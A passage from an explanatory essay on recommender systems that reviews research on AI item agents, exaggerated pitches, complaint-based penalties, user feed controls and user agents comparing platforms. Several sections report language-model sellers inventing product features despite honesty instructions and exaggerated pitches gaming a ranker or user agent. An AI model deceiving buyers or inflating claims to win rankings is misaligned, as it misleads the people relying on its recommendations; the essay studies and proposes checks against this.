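Unseen items therefore didn't need exaggeration to benefit from a pitch. In a separate check, strongly exaggerated pitches did not rank significantly higher than others, but the sample contained only 74 of them. Gong and colleagues did not train the item agents to win, nor did they test deliberate attempts to game the ranking. Exaggeration did help in another study, *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Four language-model buyers compared pairs of listings for the same product, and each preferred the one with invented features at least 80% of the time.

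### What TriRec's utilities measure

"User utility" is a predicted relevance score, and the item agent writes part of the input to that prediction. Personalised pitches raised the average score by 0.9 points, although the CDs themselves had not changed. A good pitch could help people find what they want, but if these pitches had done so, the right item's lead over the others should have grown.

The score contains some information about users' tastes. TriRec was better than the strongest competing method at ranking items that people later rated highly, and the margin was significant on three of four datasets. But that test covers only one item per user, so it can't show whether the other recommendations were worthwhile to users. The score may also become less accurate once creators adapt to it. In *CHASE* (2026), simulated creators repeatedly rewrote documents to score higher with a fixed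 language-model ranker, and its rankings diverged from independent judgments of quality.

To measure "platform utility", TriRec sorts items into eight equally large groups by past popularity and compares each group's share of exposure with its past share. The measure includes neither revenue nor retention. Suppose there were only two groups, and popular videos used to get 90% of exposure. A feed that still gives them 90% has a gap of zero, while one that gives them 70% has a gap of 0.2 and counts as less fair, even if users prefer it.

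This target fits poorly with the aim of helping unseen items. A group containing only items with no past exposure would have a target of zero, so showing them could never count as an improvement. The 43.6% increase came from the pitches, the only difference between the versions. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their target preserves past popularity bias and that an operator could choose another. A designer who adopts TriRec should choose a target openly and replace the relevance score with predicted answers to a question such as "Was this worth your time?"

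### Choosing safeguards for a feed

Restricting what an agent can claim is safer than asking it to be honest. In the tool markets, adding one sentence that told sellers to claim only what their tools return made Gemini's exaggeration mild. But Yang and colleagues tried six honesty instructions on four models that were under pressure to win sales or match a rival, and the models still invented between 43% and 93% of the features they added. A creator who runs an item agent can also delete the instruction.

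The platform should therefore check claims against records that the item agent can't edit. For the bicycle video, it could require the agent to link the claim "in two minutes" to the part of the video that shows the repair, and reject the title if the repair takes longer. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms show their own record of what each tool returns beside the seller's description. A catalogue is a weaker check if creators write the entries. None of these checks would detect a pitch that is accurate but omits the item's faults.

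TriRec only partly separates writing the pitch from controlling exposure, because the pitch affects the relevance score, which affects the ranking. An item agent can't bid money or points, but it can still use flattering language to raise its item's rank. A stricter design would rank videos on their transcripts and viewers' survey answers, and add the pitch only after the order is fixed. For new videos without survey answers, the platform could write all the descriptions itself, in one format and from checked facts. Generic pitches produced most of TriRec's exposure gain, so this might keep much of the benefit without giving each creator a persuasive agent.

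Some false claims will get through, and the platform can penalise those that viewers complain about. An honest creator also gets some complaints, so Yang and colleagues propose a penalty that ignores a normal level of them:

$$P = c\,(1 + \lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D - \tau)$$

Here $D$ is the share of buyers who complain, $\tau$ is the level the platform ignores, $r$ is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and $c$ and $\lambda$ set the penalty's severity. The penalty reduces the seller's reputation and so its future sales. The penalty rises with reputation because people scrutinise trusted sellers less and are slower to complain about them.

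In their simulated market, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the researchers set $\tau$ at about 7.5% and $\lambda$ at about 3.6. A seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. If $c$ is 1 and the complaint rate reaches 12.5%, a five-star seller loses 0.23, which is more than one star, and a two-star seller loses 0.12. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a penalty that counted every complaint.

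The penalty protected buyers mainly by moving sales away from dishonest sellers. It barely changed what the sellers wrote until the researchers followed each fall in reputation with a note prompting the agent to reconsider what it had done. With the note and a lasting memory of it, the share of invented features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On a feed, creators or their agents might learn nothing from the penalty unless the platform told them why their exposure had fallen.

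The rule stops working when misled people complain barely more often than satisfied ones. It also treats mistaken complaints as random, so rivals who organised false complaints could defeat it. Someone who tries the bicycle repair will notice that it takes ten minutes, and may complain. But one of El and Zou's trained models reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the article was at least 78, and few readers would notice. Complaints about posts like that are too rare to help, so the platform would have to compare each post with its source before showing it widely.

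## Letting users instruct the platform's feed

A user who finds that a video's "two-minute" bicycle repair takes ten minutes can complain, but only about that video. Platforms now also let users say what they want from the whole feed, increasingly in their own words.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a user can ask to see more or less of something by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes the feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. A drawback of the public format is that someone who wants fewer posts about an illness has to mention the illness to everyone.

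Instagram's Your Algorithm tool lists the topics the system associates with a user. Social Media Today reported that users could add or remove topics and tap one to see example videos. The tool began with Reels and now also covers the main feed and Explore page.

Facebook introduced its own version on October 13, 2026. Users can edit their topics or type a request to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). When they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked. The company promises that recommendations "will update in real time".

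Meta's many older controls differ in how strictly the recommender must follow them. Meta's *User Control* describes two that work as rules. One is a list of hidden words, which blocks suggested posts with those words in their captions or hashtags, and the other is a button that pauses suggested posts for 30 days. Marking a post "Not interested" only gives the recommender one more input to factor in.

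### When instructions and behaviour conflict

Facebook's new tool belongs to the second type. Trattner's *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026) reports Meta's statement that the tool combines users' instructions with the signals it already uses. Postoria's guide for marketers, *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), notes that the announcement includes no formula for weighting the two, so outsiders can't tell which takes priority when a user asks for one thing and watches another.

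Whether a user's request keeps working could depend on small details of the scoring. Suppose a street-fight video scores 0.11 for a user and a bicycle-repair video scores 0.099. The user asks for fewer fights, and the platform takes 0.05 off the score of every fight video, which puts the bicycle video ahead. A week later the user watches a few fights that a friend sent. The platform now predicts more engagement with fights, so the next one scores 0.16 before the deduction and 0.11 after it. It ranks above the bicycle video even though the platform is still applying the user's request. If the platform had instead removed fight videos after ranking, they would have stayed out of the feed.

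In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on TikTok with automated accounts. They ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account first searched for the topic and watched 25 videos. It then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers copied this For You history onto new accounts so they could treat accounts with the same past differently. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".

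Both methods reduced unwanted content, and "Not Interested" usually reduced it more. The accounts that used it had watched the videos they rejected, so at this stage the explicit signal generally counted for more than watch behaviour.

For the last 200 videos, some accounts stopped giving negative signals and went back to watching the topic. It came to dominate many of their feeds again, more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. A person who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But a person who is trying to avoid gambling and gives in one evening would send the same signal. The button rejects a single video rather than a topic, so the test doesn't show how long a typed instruction on Facebook would last.

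Trattner argues that users should be able to choose. Showing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and a platform that promises a pause shouldn't end it because the user reads one related article. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove topics entirely.

### TKGPT: from a sentence to 32 videos

Niu, Vishnuvardhan and Punnam (2025), in *Chat with the ’For You’ Algorithm*, built a prototype in which the effect of an instruction is easier to follow. TKGPT plays TikTok videos one at a time and lets the user change what comes next by chatting with a language model. Ranganathan and colleagues describe it as a partnership between two assistants. It works as follows:

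1. The user picks five hashtags and watches ten videos related to them.
2. The user tells the chatbot what to change. If they skip three videos in a row, a notification invites them to do so.
3. The Recommender Assistant turns the request into keywords for video topics.
4. The Sorting Assistant gives each keyword a weight, which determines its share of the next 32 videos.
5. The system shuffles the 32 videos and plays them.

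Suppose a user asks for mostly bicycle repair, some pottery and a little comedy, and the Sorting Assistant assigns weights of 5, 2 and 1. The next batch of 32 videos has 20 on bicycle repair, eight on pottery and four comedy clips. If the user then asks for no comedy, its weight drops to zero, and a batch of the same size has about 23 bicycle videos and nine on pottery. Watching a comedy clip to the end would not bring comedy back, because the weights come from the conversation.

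User instructions easily take priority in TKGPT because it is a research prototype with no watch-time target to meet. A platform that adopted the same two assistants could still let its usual ranker choose which pottery videos fill the eight slots.

Niu and colleagues evaluated TKGPT through interviews and a user study. Participants mainly explained their interests to it to get more relevant videos. They reported that the videos matched those interests better, and that they understood the algorithm better and felt less exploited. People whose understanding improved more also felt more in control, though this correlation doesn't show which caused the other. These opinions of a prototype are weak evidence about how people would use such a chatbot every day.

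The researchers also warn that a chatbot could narrow what people see and interrupt their viewing. The interruption may be partly a benefit, like the breaks that Kleinberg and colleagues propose.

*What happens when social media users take back control?* (Princeton Engineering, 2026) describes Bonsai, a system developed by Princeton researchers that builds a feed from a user's description of what they want, instead of adjusting an existing feed. Fifteen users of the social network Bluesky tried it in a study lasting several weeks. They discovered new content and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. The study is too small to show how many other people would make that effort.

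### How much effort steering takes

Most users still steer a feed by choosing what to watch and what to skip. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead users must think for this to be worthwhile. As in the model of the impulsive and reflective selves, the reflective self decides whether to start a video and the impulsive self decides how long to watch. The platform tries to maximise viewing and infers a user's tastes from what they start and skip.

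Suppose a user gets a value of 10 from a repair lesson and 8 from a comedy clip, but watches comedy for twice as long. Most other users prefer comedy, so the platform starts with that. If the user watches, they get 8 now and 8 from every later clip. If they skip, they get nothing now, but the platform learns their taste and shows them lessons worth 10 from then on. Let $\gamma$ be the value the user places on the next video relative to the current one. Skipping is better if

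$$\frac{10\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{8}{1-\gamma}$$

which means that $\gamma$ must be above 0.8. Shirali converts this into a horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of videos the user takes into account. The general condition is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $r_b$ is the value of the content the user prefers on reflection and $r_a$ is the value of the more tempting content. In the example, the horizon has to exceed five videos. A user who thinks less far ahead keeps watching comedy, and the feed continues to serve the platform's goal.

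A button that signals disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. The user can press it and still watch some of the comedy. They need to skip only about half of it, because a clip that holds them twice as long but that they start half as often is worth no more to the platform than a lesson. If pressing the button costs 0.5, the user gets an average of 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 = 3.5 while signalling, instead of nothing. The required horizon falls from 5 to 3.25. The table shows how it changes with the value of comedy:

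| Value of a comedy clip (a lesson is worth 10) | Horizon needed without a button | Horizon needed with a button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.25 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 11.5 |

Steering is hardest when the tempting content is almost as good as the alternative. Any one clip then rarely seems worth skipping, but the small losses add up over hundreds of clips.

The button helps only if it is convenient. In the middle row, an inconvenience of 4 would cancel the whole benefit. Kaplan and colleagues found that TikTok puts "Not Interested" in the share menu or behind a long press, where many users may never find it.

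Users don't face this burden if enough of them prefer lessons, because the platform then does best by showing them lessons from the start. When they do face it, the model probably understates the effort. It assumes that users know what each video is worth to them and that the platform interprets their choices perfectly, so one refusal can be enough. The TikTok accounts gave signals over 200 videos, and many still relapsed when the signals stopped.

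### Users acting together

Users with unusual tastes can also get help from other users, because a recommender learns about each person partly from everyone else. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies campaigns in which people deliberately engage with content they think the algorithm suppresses. In its survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

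In the model, the platform has limited data and detects only the strongest patterns in users' ratings. Suppose 60 people rate bicycle videos 1 and pottery videos 0, while 10 people do the reverse. In this example, the strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is the square root of the group's size, or about 7.7 for bicycles and 3.2 for pottery. If the platform detects only patterns stronger than 4, it misses the taste for pottery and recommends bicycle videos to everyone.

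Suppose 30 of the bicycle fans start to engage with pottery. If their behaviour amounts to a rating of 0.5, the weaker pattern reaches only 3.6 and the recommendations don't improve. If it amounts to 0.9, the pattern reaches about 4.2, so the platform detects it and recommends pottery to the people who want it. The 30 fans still get bicycle videos, because they rate those at 1. If they rated pottery above 1, the platform would infer that they preferred it too.

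A campaign therefore works when the neglected group's tastes differ enough from the majority's and the helpers engage enough to make those tastes visible without hiding their own. The helpers gain nothing themselves, so they also have to care at least a little about the neglected group. Fedorova and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding a suitable level of engagement, but it requires the participants to coordinate and share information.

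The researchers tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where people log and rate books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books published in 2015, then retrained it on data in which 80% of the users who mainly liked the most popular books had also added niche ones. Recommendations improved significantly for the readers who wanted those niche books, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, a real campaign would struggle to recruit 80% of mainstream readers.

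A successful campaign may even benefit a platform that measures its success by engagement. In the pottery example, total ratings rise from 70 to 97. The minority gets better recommendations, but the platform has no reason to change what it optimises for.

### Choosing what to tell the platform

A user can also withhold or alter the information they provide, most obviously by exaggerating, but a platform that expects exaggeration will discount what users tell it. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) shows when a user's report can still influence such a platform.

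Suppose a platform must decide what share of a feed should be repair lessons. The platform's ideal share depends on information only the user has, and the platform considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The user always wants a share 0.1 higher than the platform does. A precise report wouldn't be credible, because the user would add 0.1 to it. But the user can credibly report whether the platform's ideal share is below or above 0.3. The platform then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the platform's ideal share is exactly 0.3, the user wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. At any other value, the user does better by telling the truth.

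As the difference grows, the lower range shrinks, and it disappears when the difference reaches 0.25. From that point on, every user would claim to be in the upper range, so the platform would learn nothing from the report and ignore it. Vague information can therefore help a user whose interests mostly agree with the platform's, but not one whose interests differ widely.

A user has a better chance of influencing the platform when a report covers several matters at once. Aryal and colleagues prove that, if the platform's expectations are symmetric in every direction around their average, some report can influence it no matter how much its goals conflict with the user's. The user can report on something the two don't disagree about. For instance, a platform may want longer sessions than the user does but have no preference between pottery and chess, so it can believe a user who asks for pottery.

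This strategy applies to information that users supply, such as stated interests, survey answers or a viewing history imported from elsewhere. It doesn't work as well for watch time, which the platform records directly. The theory also assumes that each side knows the other's goals, but users and platforms rarely do. Few people would do these calculations without software.

### Whether users gain real authority

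TikTok responded to "Not Interested" even when accounts had watched the videos they rejected, which is the best evidence that controls give users some authority. Blocking specific words also limits what a recommender can show, regardless of its predictions. Users can make distinctions in a typed request that a menu doesn't allow, such as Trattner's example of a reader who wants to keep their local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos.

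However, these tools mostly let users choose topics, not the goal of the ranking. Someone who asks for pottery may get the pottery videos most likely to keep them watching. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* suggests that the tool could increase engagement and time spent if people feel their feeds match their interests better. Even if this forecast came true, it wouldn't show that users lacked real control, since people who get what they asked for may reasonably watch more. A better test is whether the platform obeys instructions that reduce watch time, such as a request to exclude a topic the user watches compulsively.

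The stronger objection is that controls make users responsible for correcting a feed they didn't design. Few users turned on Meta's option to hide the number of likes, and if typed instructions are used as rarely, they will do little for most people. Those with the most to gain may also be the least likely to use them, because in Shirali's model the users who fail to steer their feeds are those who don't look far ahead. Trattner similarly argues that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

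European law partly covers users' control over their feeds. According to Trattner, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any ways users can influence them, and the largest platforms must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Guidelines for protecting minors go further and recommend that users' feedback have lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

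When a user rejects a topic, a designer can reduce the burden by asking whether they want less of it, a pause or none at all. The platform should enforce a pause or an exclusion after ranking, so that later viewing can't override it, and show users how it interpreted their request and when any pause will end. It can also use these requests to adjust feeds for people who never make any. If many users who see street fights ask for fewer of them, the platform should test showing fewer by default.

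## Giving users an agent that compares platforms

Even a platform that follows every request users make about topics chooses the goal of its ranking. Users could get around this with a user agent, software that requests, compares or filters recommendations on their behalf. For example, someone with a slipping bicycle chain would describe the problem to the agent, which would ask several video platforms for a repair lesson, rank their offers and show the best few. Each platform might use a platform agent to choose and describe what it offers, but no platform would decide which offer the user sees first.

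Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, propose running such an agent on the user's own device. There it could use the user's calendar, budget and activity in other apps without uploading them by default. It would send each platform only the details a request needs, check the offers against the user's rules and make the final choice itself.

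They argue that a platform can't also be the user's trusted agent, because making a model more capable only makes it better at whatever its owner rewards, such as retention or revenue. The conflict also becomes harder to notice when software acts for people instead of showing them a list. A platform's agent could leave out a competitor, choose the platform's own service by default or make it slightly harder to switch. Each decision might look reasonable, but the effects would add up over a long task.

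"Can't" is too strong, since Kuaishou raised both reported satisfaction and time in its app. The argument is most convincing for choices between platforms, where a video app has an obvious reason not to recommend a rival and the user can't see what it left out. The paper's authors are not entirely neutral either, since two of them work at Huawei, a phone maker that could gain influence if people relied on an agent on their device instead of separate apps.

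### Agents that work on one platform

The simplest user agents rearrange what a single platform already offers. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) describes iAgent, a design from 2025, as working this way. If a platform suggests ten long videos, iAgent can put the shortest first but can't find a shorter one elsewhere.

Sato's own agent searches further by following the platform's links to related items. A language model picks the most promising item from the current list, opens its page in the background and adds the page's recommendations to the list. After eight pages, it chooses ten items that fit the user's request. The user doesn't need the platform's data or permission.

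In one test, simulated users wanted five films from before 1990 and five newer ones. AgentRecommender achieved this split for 68% of users, while the platform's own list achieved it for none. For kitchen and home products, the target was five items below $19.99 and five at or above that price. AgentRecommender met it for 64% of users, compared with 16% for the platform's list. Reordering the platform's list did no better than leaving it unchanged, because the same ten items remained. The model was given only titles, without release years or prices, so it had to rely on its training for that information.

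Sato didn't ask whether anyone preferred the new lists. The search also starts from the platform's recommendations, so it can miss items that are many links away, and it can't reach anything that only another platform offers.

### A simulated market of competing platforms

To study comparisons across platforms, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, built six virtual shops from Amazon data on musical instruments, video games and sports equipment. Language models played every role:

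1. A simulated user writes a request. The researchers derived it from a product that a real customer had rated at least four stars, without telling the platforms or the user agent which product it was.
2. The user agent condenses the request and the user's history into a short description and sends it to all six platforms.
3. Each platform offers one product and writes a pitch for it.
4. The user agent ranks the offers and shows the user the top three.
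5. The user buys one of them or nothing.

For comparison, some users had no agent and instead entered one randomly chosen platform, where they saw three products. The product they wanted was among the candidates about a fifth of the time, compared with nearly nine tenths when the agent queried every platform. Users with an agent bought the product they wanted 4.2 to 4.8 times as often as those without one.

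Most of this difference follows from how the researchers built the market. Each product belonged to one platform and had a 10% chance of also appearing on each of the others. If a platform stocked the wanted product, the simulation made it a candidate at least 80% of the time. These settings alone give the wanted product a 20% chance of being a candidate on one random platform and an 87% chance across all six. A real guitarist would know which shops are good for guitars, so an agent would improve their options less.

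Asking more platforms wasn't always better. When Hong and colleagues increased the number from six to 24, the chance that at least one offered the wanted product rose by 8 percentage points, but purchases of it fell by 13 points because more offers were competing for the same three places on the shortlist. Lengthening the shortlist from one place to six put the product on it 38 points more often but raised purchases by only 2 points. An agent may therefore do better to ask a few suitable platforms than to ask all of them.

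The platforms also competed through their pitches. A third of them stressed evidence and limitations, a third balanced strengths and weaknesses, and a third exaggerated by writing confidently and playing down drawbacks, without inventing facts. The exaggerating third took 73–78% of first places on the agent's lists. Their advantage grew when every platform stocked the same products. When platforms with different styles pitched the product that the agent ranked first, the exaggerated pitch won 97.5% of the time.

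Hong and colleagues then gave the user agent a credibility record for each platform. After a purchase, a model compared the pitch with the user's simulated review and recorded whether the review supported the claims. The agent kept up to ten notes per platform and consulted them before ranking new offers. The exaggerators' share of first-place rankings fell to 36–41%, close to their one-third share of the market, and purchases of the wanted product rose by 5.8 percentage points.

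The record covers the platform's honesty rather than the user's satisfaction. In one case, a platform offered a guitarist a speaker but warned that it was designed for bass. The guitarist disliked the sound and returned the speaker, but the platform still received a good mark because its warning had been accurate. With a record based on star ratings, the platform would have received a bad mark despite its warning.

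Agents that pooled their records detected exaggeration sooner. Over the first 50 rounds, exaggerators got 39% of first places with pooled records and 57% with separate ones, though the difference had almost disappeared after 100 rounds. Exaggerators' share of first places also depends on the model. When GLM-5.2 ranked the sports products, they took only 46% even without records.

These platforms never changed their style, which made them easy to learn about. A real platform could describe its products honestly until it had a good record, then start to exaggerate.

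### How corrections work when platforms adapt

A companion paper by the same group, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, models platforms that can adjust their claims. An item has a true value $r$ to the user, between 0 and 1. The platform chooses how much to exaggerate, $\lambda$, and reports

$$A = r + \lambda(1-r)$$

An honest platform sets $\lambda = 0$, while one with $\lambda = 1$ always reports the maximum. If a video is worth 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the platform reports 0.8.

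The user agent subtracts a correction $\omega$ from each platform's reports. The correction starts at zero and changes only when the user has tried something from that platform and the agent has learned its true value:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \eta\,(A - r - \omega)$$

The rate $\eta$ sets how much weight the latest experience gets. When $\eta = 1$, the correction equals the most recent overstatement. After the video above, the correction would be 0.2, so another report of 0.8 would count as 0.6.

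The agent usually picks the platform with the highest corrected score, but its choice is partly random. It picks a platform with probability proportional to $e^{(A-\omega)/\nu}$, where $\nu$ is the noise scale. At $\nu = 1$, the agent picks a platform with a score of 1 only about 2.7 times as often as one with a score of 0.

Without corrections, the market has an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum, because a platform that reported less than its rivals would lose users. The agent then can't tell the offers apart and chooses at random. Suppose three platforms have videos worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to a user. At a noise scale of 0.1, the user would get about 0.88 on average from accurate reports but 0.6 from identical ones. With identical reports, a user already on the best platform would lose a third of the value by using the agent. Zheng and colleagues do not show that platforms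 would necessarily reach this equilibrium.

Corrections can give users accurate scores even if platforms keep exaggerating. If all three platforms keep claiming 1, trying each one once produces corrections of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Subtracting these from the claims gives the true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If a platform keeps changing how much it exaggerates, however, its corrected scores will remain wrong because the corrections are based on old claims.

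### How much feedback the agent needs

Zheng and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well users do, on average, compared with staying on their original platform:

$$U - B \ge G - \frac{n\Psi}{T} - \frac{\delta}{2\nu}$$

$U$ is the average value users get with the agent over $T$ interactions each, and $B$ is what they would have got on the original platform. $G$ is how much they would gain if the agent knew every true value but chose with the same randomness. The next term is the value lost while the agent learns about $n$ platforms, where $\Psi = 1 - e^{-1/\nu}$ with full updating. The last term accounts for changes in how much platforms exaggerate, where $\delta$ is the largest variation, for any user, in the gap between a platform's reports and the true values.

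Users are therefore sure to do at least as well on average if

$$T \ge \frac{n\Psi}{G - \delta/(2\nu)}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. Take 10 platforms, a noise scale of 1, full updating and a gain of 0.1. $\Psi$ is then about 0.632. If exaggeration is steady, $\delta$ is zero and the requirement is 6.32/0.1 = 63.2, so 64 interactions suffice. If the gap varies by 0.1, the denominator halves to 0.05 and the requirement rises to 127. If it varies by 0.2, the denominator is zero, and no amount of feedback guarantees a benefit.

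Doubling the number of platforms doubles the feedback the agent needs, because each platform needs its own record and a user tests only one at a time. Suppose a user's original platform is worth 0.5, a new one is worth 1, and 28 others are worth 0, but all 30 claim to be worth 1. Over the first 15 choices, the user gets an average of at most 0.1. The better platform is available throughout, but the agent is still finding out which of the others are worthless.

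The method suits feeds better than shops in one respect, because a viewer of short videos might supply 64 interactions in an evening, while someone who buys a laptop every four years never will. However, it assumes that the agent learns exactly how much the user valued each item. Laptop buyers find out whether the battery lasts, but the value of a video is harder to observe. An agent that inferred it from watch time would repeat the platforms' mistake of treating tempting videos as good ones, and asking the user about every video would soon annoy them.

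### What happened in the simulations

The guarantee can be very cautious. In one simulated market it required 1,465 interactions, but users were already clearly better off on average after 128. Zheng and colleagues also tested markets to which the useful form of the guarantee doesn't apply, because platforms learned by trial and error how much exaggeration paid. The table shows the average change in value relative to the original platform, with 16 platforms and 4,096 interactions per user:

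| Market | Without corrections | With corrections | 95% interval with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented users and items | −0.039 | +0.048 | 0.039 to 0.058 |
| Amazon products, value based on product text | −0.014 | −0.008 | −0.016 to 0.000 |
| Amazon products, value based on ratings | +0.006 | +0.009 | 0.002 to 0.015 |

Corrections helped in all three markets. In the main Amazon test (second row), users still did slightly worse on average than on their original platform, and about two thirds of them were worse off. The interval just includes zero, so the average loss may be due to chance. When platforms exaggerated by fixed amounts, the loss was about the same and just statistically significant.

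False claims explain little of the Amazon result, since the average user would have lost a little even if the agent had known every true value. The best offer was worth only 0.039 more than the original platform's, compared with 0.178 in the invented market, and randomness in the agent's choices reduced the value by 0.046. Lowering the noise scale from 0.1 to 0.03 turned the average into a small gain, though not a statistically significant one. But less noise also makes the agent more sensitive to changes in exaggeration. In the guarantee, a variation of 0.1 means a loss of 0.05 at a noise scale of 1 and 0.5 at a scale of 0.1.

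The first Amazon test measures value by how closely a product's description matches the user's request, which the researchers generated from past purchases. In a check on real ratings, a similar text match was a poor predictor of how much people liked a product. The second test uses ratings predicted by another model, but that model predicted no better than one that ignored individual tastes. Since the choice of measure determines whether users gain or lose, a designer can't tell from either test whether real shoppers would benefit.

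### When competition can make up for misaligned goals

A platform can also mislead users with true but selective advice, which a record of false claims would miss. Competition between AI providers can sometimes help. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study providers that each have their own goals. They find that if a user's goal is approximately a weighted average of the providers' goals, competition can give the user nearly the same outcome as a provider with exactly the user's goals.

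In the following invented example, two providers advise a user on what to watch. The user's benefit is the average of theirs:

| What the user watches | Provider A's benefit | Provider B's benefit | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own film | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B's own film | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| An independent repair lesson | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Each provider would prefer to promote its own film. But if the user follows A and watches A's film, B gets nothing. If B recommends the lesson instead, the user switches to B, and B gets a benefit of 6. A has the same reason to recommend the lesson if the user is watching B's film. The only stable outcome is the one that is best for the user, even though neither provider shares the user's goal.

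The proof generalises this reasoning. If the user could do better, the weighted average of the providers' benefits could also be higher, so at least one provider would gain by giving better advice.

Now suppose both providers earn money from advertising, and an evening of comedy clips is worth 8 to each of them but only 3 to the user. Neither has a reason to recommend the lesson. No weighted average of their goals matches the user's, because both value the clips more than the user does. This is the more likely problem for feeds, since many platforms benefit from longer viewing. Adding more platforms that earn money this way wouldn't help, but adding one provider whose income depends on satisfied users could.

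With several users, the outcome depends on whether providers can treat them differently. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) describes two providers that would each gain a little by informing one user but lose more by informing the other. If they have to give everyone the same answers, both may say nothing useful. If they can personalise their answers, each informs the user it wants to inform, and both users benefit. Personalisation protects users under these conditions, although people often worry that it makes manipulation easier.

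The theory makes the strong assumption that users know how useful each provider is to them and choose the best. Its guarantee is also limited to what a fully aligned provider could do with information that the competing providers share. Collina and colleagues tested the main condition on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Combinations of models matched most groups' views fairly well, and adding models improved the match. But these results provide little evidence about whether the companies' commercial interests are varied enough.

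### Who pays for the agent

A user agent can have a conflict of interest too. Suppose two shops sell the same bicycle-repair stand. One charges $50 and pays the agent's owner a 2% commission, while the other charges $55 and pays 10%. The owner earns $1 if the user buys the cheaper stand and $5.50 if they buy the other, so it has an incentive to have the agent recommend the worse deal. A flat subscription would remove this incentive, but users would have to pay for it.

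The best-known personal agent so far is Muse, launched in September 2026 by Meta, a company that runs feeds. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a private agent that helps people meet their goals. Muse books, buys and negotiates for its users, and Meta promises to keep their conversations away from advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). It is free (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*) and soon reached the top of Apple's App Store (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*).

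Three weeks later, Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) introduced a version of Muse for small businesses. Meta could therefore supply both the buyer's and the seller's agents in the same transaction, while also selling the seller advertisements. This does not show that Muse favours advertisers, but a promise about conversations covers only how Meta uses data. Meta could keep that promise even if its agent favoured shops that advertise on Instagram.

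Zhang and colleagues recognise that whoever provides the agent could become a new gatekeeper. They want users to be able to inspect and override the agent's preferences, and to change providers without losing its memory. That memory should include the credibility records. Without them, a new agent would have to learn again, and in the example with 10 platforms it could need another 64 interactions before it was sure to be worth using.

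Platforms may also refuse to deal with user agents, because the agents would make them interchangeable suppliers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms open their systems to agents in exchange for users who know what they want, with some form of revenue sharing. This could recreate the problem of the repair stand, because the agent's owner would earn more from platforms that share more of their revenue. If all platforms shared revenue at the same rate, the owner would have less incentive to favor some of them, but would still earn more from expensive purchases.

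### When the agent misunderstands

An agent without any conflict of interest can still pursue the wrong goal. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a reliable laptop for work". The agent might buy the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore the user's unstated wishes about weight, brand and looks. An agent can also make a request too precise. If it turns "light, with a long battery life" into "under 1.2 kg, with at least 16 hours", it will reject a laptop that weighs 1.25 kg and runs for 24 hours, though the user might have loved it.

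Credibility records don't catch these mistakes, because every claim about the laptop may be true. Comparing platforms doesn't help either if the agent sends the same misreading to all of them, as it would have in the market Hong and colleagues simulated. Sun recommends that agents ask about ambiguous points before they act.

This is harder for entertainment, where people often can't say what they want until they see it. Sun expects agents to take over mainly purchases and bookings, because nobody can watch a film on someone else's behalf. Agents could still filter or schedule what people watch. An agent for a feed might therefore do best to remove what its user has clearly rejected and let the user choose from the rest.

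### When everyone has an agent

Even agents that understand and serve their users can produce a bad result for the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. It tested up to five models in four settings where users' requests competed for something limited: a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and a group order or booking.

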